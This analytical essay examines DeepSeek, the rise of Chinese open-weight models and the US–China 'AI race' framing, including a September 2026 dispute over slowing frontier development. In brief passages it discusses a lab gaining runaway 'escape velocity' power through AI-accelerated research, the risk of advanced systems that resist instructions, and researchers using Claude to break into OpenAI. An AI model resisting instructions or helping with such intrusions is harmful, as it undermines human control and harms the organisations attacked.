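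The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought people were making too much of DeepSeek's training cost. In *DeepSeek Lemon, It's Wednesday* (2025), he went through what the figure covered and suggested that the excitement might help OpenAI. Many people had tried an early version of ChatGPT, found it unimpressive and ignored AI for two years. DeepSeek's free app showed them how far the technology had come, and OpenAI could adopt DeepSeek's methods and win those users back. Mowshowitz also quoted Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, who judged R1 very good but "not generally a better model than o1 or Claude".

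But R1's low price was a real advantage. Azeem Azhar, another writer in Sun's round-up, put it at about a tenth of o1's for roughly the same performance. Customers pay that price regardless of what DeepSeek spent on training, so correcting the $5.6 million figure did not remove the threat to American companies' revenue.

Spencer's January 27 subtitle, like RUSI, emphasizes efficiency. The phrase "isn't just about compute" still leaves compute an important role, so the subtitle is also compatible with Allen's position. Neither of Spencer's January subtitles mentions export controls or repeats the training cost.

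### The distillation charge

On January 28, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, claimed there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models to train its own, according to a TechCrunch headline in Spuler's bibliography. If he was right, DeepSeek's costs were low partly because OpenAI had already paid for some of the work.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* responds to the broader charge that most Chinese progress comes from theft or distillation. It notes that researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers, and that most or all labs distill models, including those of domestic competitors. The first point shows that China has the talent to make its own advances. The second excuses distillation as common practice more than it denies that Chinese labs rely on it. Neither point establishes what DeepSeek did.

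Distillation cannot account for everything in R1. GRPO rewards a model for its own correct answers and does not need another model's output. Other researchers soon got the method to work too. Spuler lists a February 2025 report on Open Reasoner Zero, an open project that matched DeepSeek's training results in a thirtieth of the steps. The distillation charge is more plausible for V3, whose training text could have included ChatGPT's answers, either by design or because the web already contained many of them.

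On April 22, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would restrict foreign companies from distilling leading American models. In *Eight Days in China*, White objects that American businesses now use many of the Chinese open-weight models that benefit from distillation, and that the law would harm American researchers and developers at least as much as Chinese labs. The second claim seems too strong, because American developers would lose some free models, while Chinese labs would lose a source of training data and still face a shortage of chips.

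### Chinese models in 2026

Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) traces much of the growth in Chinese open models during 2025 to DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek became the most followed organization on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and Alibaba's Qwen became the fourth. By December 2025, Silicon Valley startups were building products on Qwen, according to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (2025).

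At first this did little harm to OpenAI or Anthropic. According to a study cited in a commentary on Tufts University's website, closed models had kept about 75% of usage since DeepSeek's launch on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds of models. Chinese open models had mostly taken their share from other open models. Meta was therefore the most exposed of the three American companies in Spencer's January 30 subtitle, because its Llama models were the best-known American open-weight family.

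By July 2026, the five most used models on OpenRouter each week were all Chinese open-weight models, according to Axios's *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). They came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai. The ranking probably exaggerates the Chinese share of the whole market, because OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around, and many large customers buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. But it fits Axios's explanation that most corporate work, such as summarizing documents or routine coding, does not need the smartest model.

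The gap in quality also narrowed. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought ByteDance might be only six months behind the leaders but doubted that Chinese companies could "innovate beyond the frontier". Caixin Global's *Why ByteDance Matters More Than DeepSeek in the Global AI Race* (2026) reported his comments, along with DeepSeek's plan to release V4 in February and hopes that it would rival Claude and GPT at programming.

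Moonshot, a Chinese startup, released Kimi K3 in July. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* described the release as a sign that the US–China gap was much smaller than people had thought. Many had expected China to need months, or more than a year, to match Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model, but Brookings now thought a match "might be around the corner". In December 2026, the best open-weight models were Chinese and still some months behind the strongest American models.

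Andreessen's reaction looks better after Kimi K3 than it did in early 2025, when DeepSeek could still have been an exception. Mowshowitz and Lee were right about the market, since Nvidia's shares soon recovered. The prediction that advanced chips would stop mattering has been the least accurate. Brookings notes that the newest Chinese models are reaching trillions of parameters, several times the size of V3, and models that large need a lot of hardware even when only a fraction of the parameters are active.

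Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a House committee in April 2026 that China's AI startups still had far less compute than their American competitors. He blamed the export controls, weaker Chinese chips and a lack of capital. He said the shortage is also why these companies work so hard on efficiency, using mixture-of-experts models and newer methods such as DeepSeek's sparse attention, which reduces the compute needed to process long texts. The controls have therefore limited Chinese labs' compute much more than the quality of the models those labs release.

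## AI supremacy as a contest between states

Writers usually use "AI supremacy" to refer to competition between countries. Carchidi and Soliman's *The Role of the Middle East in the US-China Race to AI Supremacy* (2024), from a Washington think tank, is a typical example. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) treated China and AI supremacy as the decade's two decisive geopolitical topics, now merging into a single threat. The tagline of Spencer's newsletter in Reletter's directory is about business instead. It lists op-eds, research summaries, guest contributions and information about AI startups, with nothing on China or security.

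### How Spencer uses the phrase

Spencer came closest to defining supremacy in his DeepSeek subtitle of January 2025, where he made it depend on efficient, widely accessible models as well as on compute and American leadership. Accessibility is an odd basis for supremacy, because the more accessible a model is, the less of a lead it gives its home country. An American company can run a DeepSeek model the same day DeepSeek publishes the weights.

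*The Technological Singularity will Begin in China*, an older post from a separate newsletter, Last Futurist (2023), takes a much harder line and calls AI supremacy "a winner-takes all zero-sum game". The singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology starts to advance too fast for people to follow. The post has no byline, but its writer is a Canadian living in Taiwan who covers emerging technology for a living. Spencer's Reletter profile carries the Taiwanese and Canadian flags, so he probably wrote it.

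The post forecasts that China will become the world's leading innovator around 2032, without needing to copy anyone, and will dominate fields from robotics to biotechnology by mid-century. Its main evidence is an Australian Strategic Policy Institute study that ranked China first in 37 of 44 critical technologies. The study measured research output, a weak guide to who will build the best products, and the post says China's strength in AI research is in quantity and "not necessarily" quality. The study also ranked the United States first in high-performance computing, the field on the list closest to AI compute.

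The writer predicts that China will win but doesn't wish for it. He calls himself "politically agnostic" and doesn't care whether American sanctions give the United States more time, but he thinks they backfire because cutting China off from Nvidia, AMD and ASML makes it develop its own supply chain faster. If the writer is Spencer, this argument gives the reasoning that his 2025 headline about Huawei and SMIC left out.

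The post treats countries as the competitors and companies mainly as national assets. But it also describes AI research as "very collaborative and global", which is hard to reconcile with a contest that only one side can win.

### The guest writers on China

Several of the newsletter's guests have worked in China. CT Zhao writes about technology from Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city, and used to work for Guancha, a nationalist news site, and the *Global Times*, a Communist Party tabloid. According to Zhao's Reletter biography, Zhao offers "another side of views for Chinese technology" and the opinions are Zhao's own. Han Chen, who works in Hangzhou and Beijing, covers AI, semiconductors and consumer electronics and has contributed to the business publication Caixin. Dermot McGrath, an Irish investor and self-described optimist, spent twelve years in China and co-founded a venture capital fund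 there.

Reletter does not match these writers to particular posts, and their biographies are not enough to compare their opinions with Spencer's. Their backgrounds do suggest that he wanted the perspective of journalists and investors close to Chinese companies, since much of the American debate comes from former officials and security think tanks. McGrath also looks for business opportunities involving China, so he has a commercial reason to stress its strengths.

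Spencer chooses at least some of his guests. In *Meet Your Overlords*, Roach (2026) thanks him for inviting her to contribute an essay on the AI economy, which he published that November. But a guest's specialty does not always determine the subject. Michael Fritzell, who researches Asian shares, wrote that month about using Claude for financial analysis.

### The case for a race

The US government has adopted the race framing as policy. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" on the cover, as Phenomenal World (2025) notes. Axios lists the fear of China behind this framing as one of the few beliefs Trump and Biden share.

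Part of the case is military. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, predicted that future armies will consist of drones and robots run by AI. A country with clearly better AI could then have better weapons even if its rival has just as many. The Atlantic Council's *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence* describes broader stakes: how societies work and make decisions, and which countries have power over others. It ranks the contest as the most consequential in technology since the start of the nuclear age, but does not expect it to end in a single superweapon.

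Even if all this is true, the race argument also requires that whoever leads can stay ahead. Electricity changed armies and economies too, but it spread to every country that could afford it.

*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* sets out how that might happen. It considers how much power a company or government has, how fast it is gaining more, how willing its rivals are to join forces, and how strong they would be together. A leader becomes dominant if it reaches a self-sustaining level of power, which the essay calls "escape velocity", before its rivals can recognize the threat, coordinate and respond. The idea grew out of a public argument between the investor Gavin Baker and two people from Anthropic over whether one company could become dominant in this way.

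AI that speeds up AI research is the most plausible way to get there. Suppose one lab is six months ahead when its models become good enough to double its pace. By the time its rival reaches the same level six months later, the leader has made a year's worth of progress at the old pace. The rival's pace then doubles too, so it stays six months behind, but the gap in ability is twice as large. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism isn't far-fetched. In September 2026 Anthropic said that AI "leads" more than a quarter of its research and development.

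The example assumes that the rival has to make every advance for itself. The rival could instead copy the leader's methods, train on its outputs or steal its secrets, and so catch up sooner. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a basic disagreement between people who expect rivals to imitate breakthroughs quickly and those who think catching up will become slower and more expensive. So far Chinese labs have followed within months. That counts against a permanent lead today, but it is weak evidence about what will happen once AI does most of the research.

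### Is there anything to win?

Critics complain that nobody knows what winning would involve. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, an article on Rhodium Group's website, finds that neither governments nor companies have a clear vision of what winning means or what geopolitical returns their investments will bring. Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 73* collects similar arguments from Substack writers, who think that the race has no finish line, that the US and China are running different races, or that one of them doesn't believe it is racing.

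There is some support for the idea that the United States and China are competing in different areas of AI. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) contrasts American innovation, which relies on private investment, with Chinese innovation, which follows state planning. It puts the United States ahead in large models and the software around them, and China ahead in AI for machines that act in the physical world. Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons* attributes the split to each country's existing strengths, which are cloud computing, software and finance in the United States and mass manufacturing in China.

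A contest can matter even if it has no finish line. Two navies never finish competing, but it matters a great deal which one is stronger when a war starts. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* argues that the answer depends on whether the United States and China are in an existential struggle. If they are, any lasting advantage for one could be dangerous to the other, but if they mostly compete for customers, both can do well.

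Because the race has no finish line, the common argument for taking almost any risk to be first is weaker. That argument assumes that the first country to build some particular system wins for good. Otherwise, a six-month lead is useful but has limited value, and a government can weigh it against the harm an accident could cause.

Sebastian Mallaby, a writer on finance and technology, even doubts that a large American lead would be safe. In *The AI Trilemma*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, he suggests that stronger Chinese AI might be stabilizing, because the only country ever to drop atomic bombs did so while it had a monopoly on them. The history is less clear, because the American monopoly lasted four years after Hiroshima and Nagasaki without another atomic attack. Nuclear deterrence is also a poor model for AI, because it depends on nobody daring to use the weapons, and governments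 and criminals can use AI for cyberattacks every day.

### Adoption, openness and commercial interest

Other critics think Washington is measuring the wrong thing. Asia Society argues that the United States is spending on an arms race while China competes on innovation and platforms, which last longer. It notes that China accounts for 54% of new industrial robots installed worldwide, produces about half of the world's AI researchers and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined.

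The electricity figure is the most directly useful of these, because data centres need so much power. The robot figure partly reflects the size of China's manufacturing sector, and many industrial robots repeat fixed movements without advanced AI. Some of the researchers China trains also leave the country.

Those who put compute first reply that adoption uses compute too. A country that wants AI in every office and factory needs chips to run it, and more of them as models take on longer tasks. CFR's *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*, Mallaby's interview with ChinaTalk's founder, Jordan Schneider, states the compute-first view in its title. Feith, who also puts compute first, grants that China has excellent engineers, plentiful energy and a government able to mobilize resources. The adoption argument is strongest for small, cheap models that run on ordinary hardware,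 and weakest for agents that work for hours.

Fortune's opinion piece *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs. China* (2026) proposes that the dividing line is between open and closed models instead of between the two countries. It forecasts that big technology companies will spend about $1 trillion in the United States in 2026. It argues that if open models keep catching up at a fraction of the cost, the leading labs should offer competitive open models of their own and work with Chinese labs on safety. Spencer's emphasis on accessibility is closer to this position than to the zero-sum view in the 2023 post.

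Customers in other countries already seem to care about openness. Fortune's *Outside the U.S. and Europe, the momentum of China's open source AI* (2025) describes a business conference in Malaysia where companies wanted to build on open models and were increasingly choosing Chinese ones. But openness does not replace national rivalry, because the best open models are Chinese, and a Malaysian company that picks one usually adds to China's influence. An openly released model also cannot be recalled if it is dangerous.

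The most cynical explanation of the race framing is that its promoters profit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI data company Scale AI, bought in *The Washington Post* the day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025. In it, Wang told the president that America "Must Win the AI War" and linked to a five-point plan. Companies like Wang's gain from government spending on AI and light regulation, and a foreign threat is a good argument for both.

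The companies have a real financial motive to warn about Chinese AI, but that does not make the argument false. Officials with nothing to sell have also worried about it, and a company can profit from a correct warning. By September 2026, the companies' leaders were asking for restraint, while the president was insisting on the race.

### The September 2026 dispute over slowing down

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that the industry should slow the growth of its most advanced models' abilities. Parekh's *AI* (2026), a weekly round-up, summarizes the plan. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access and letting them publish their findings. The rest of the plan depended on others, because Amodei wanted democracies to coordinate and wanted protection from antitrust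 law, which normally punishes competitors who agree to hold back.

Amodei's rivals agreed with him, but Trump described the calls for restraint as a conspiracy against AI and data centres, adding that "the only one that is happy about it is China" and "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (2026), Hashim, Irwin and Ford call his stance terrible policy and terrible politics. They cite one poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity", and another in which 60% of the electorate believed that AI executives were telling the truth about the dangers. Neither poll shows how people would vote if slowing down clearly meant falling behind China.

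Amodei asked whether AI was advancing faster than people could make it safe, but Trump replied by asking who would gain if America slowed. By that standard, any delay seems to help China, however good the reasons for it. Amodei's plan was open to this criticism because it relied on coordination among democracies, which would not bind Chinese labs.

The reply is weaker than it looks. If the United States has the large and growing advantage in compute that Feith describes, it can delay briefly and keep its lead. Anyone who accepts that advantage needs a further reason to think a few weeks or months would be fatal. The reason could be that Chinese models are only months behind, or that secrets leak. That same September, security researchers used Claude to break into OpenAI and reached many of its algorithmic secrets. A lab that protects its secrets better keeps more of its lead, so it can slow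 down with less risk of losing it.

The deeper disagreement is over which danger is worse. Slowing down unilaterally is risky if the main danger is a hostile government with better AI. But if the main danger is that nobody can control the most advanced systems, building them first offers no protection, and slowing down can make sense even if China doesn't.

Trump also assumes that the world is safer if advanced AI comes from the United States. By contrast, the 2023 post that Spencer probably wrote predicts that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most tasks) will arrive in China, which it credits with "the actual means of regulating it". This is the nearest the post comes to discussing AI risk. It even describes Chinese censorship as an advantage in building convenient consumer products. But a government that can control a chatbot's output cannot necessarily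 control a system that resists instructions, and the post does not distinguish between these two kinds of control.

Washington was also pursuing diplomacy with China that month. President Xi was due there on September 24, around the time of the first US–China talks devoted to AI. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3*, a podcast episode recorded beforehand, the host Nathan Labenz complained that Americans rarely ask what their goal in the rivalry is. His own answer was a negotiated peace that he called a "Pax Robotica". Such an agreement would meet Trump's objection because both countries would slow down, though each would need a way to check on the other.

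Industry donors had meanwhile been funding opposition to regulation. Leading the Future, a political fundraising group, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. By October 2026 it was reporting no new donations for the previous quarter, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

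That month a new body in Washington, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first meeting. It commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to set up an incident-reporting system. Neither measure requires a lab to slow down, so even a government determined to win the race could accept both.
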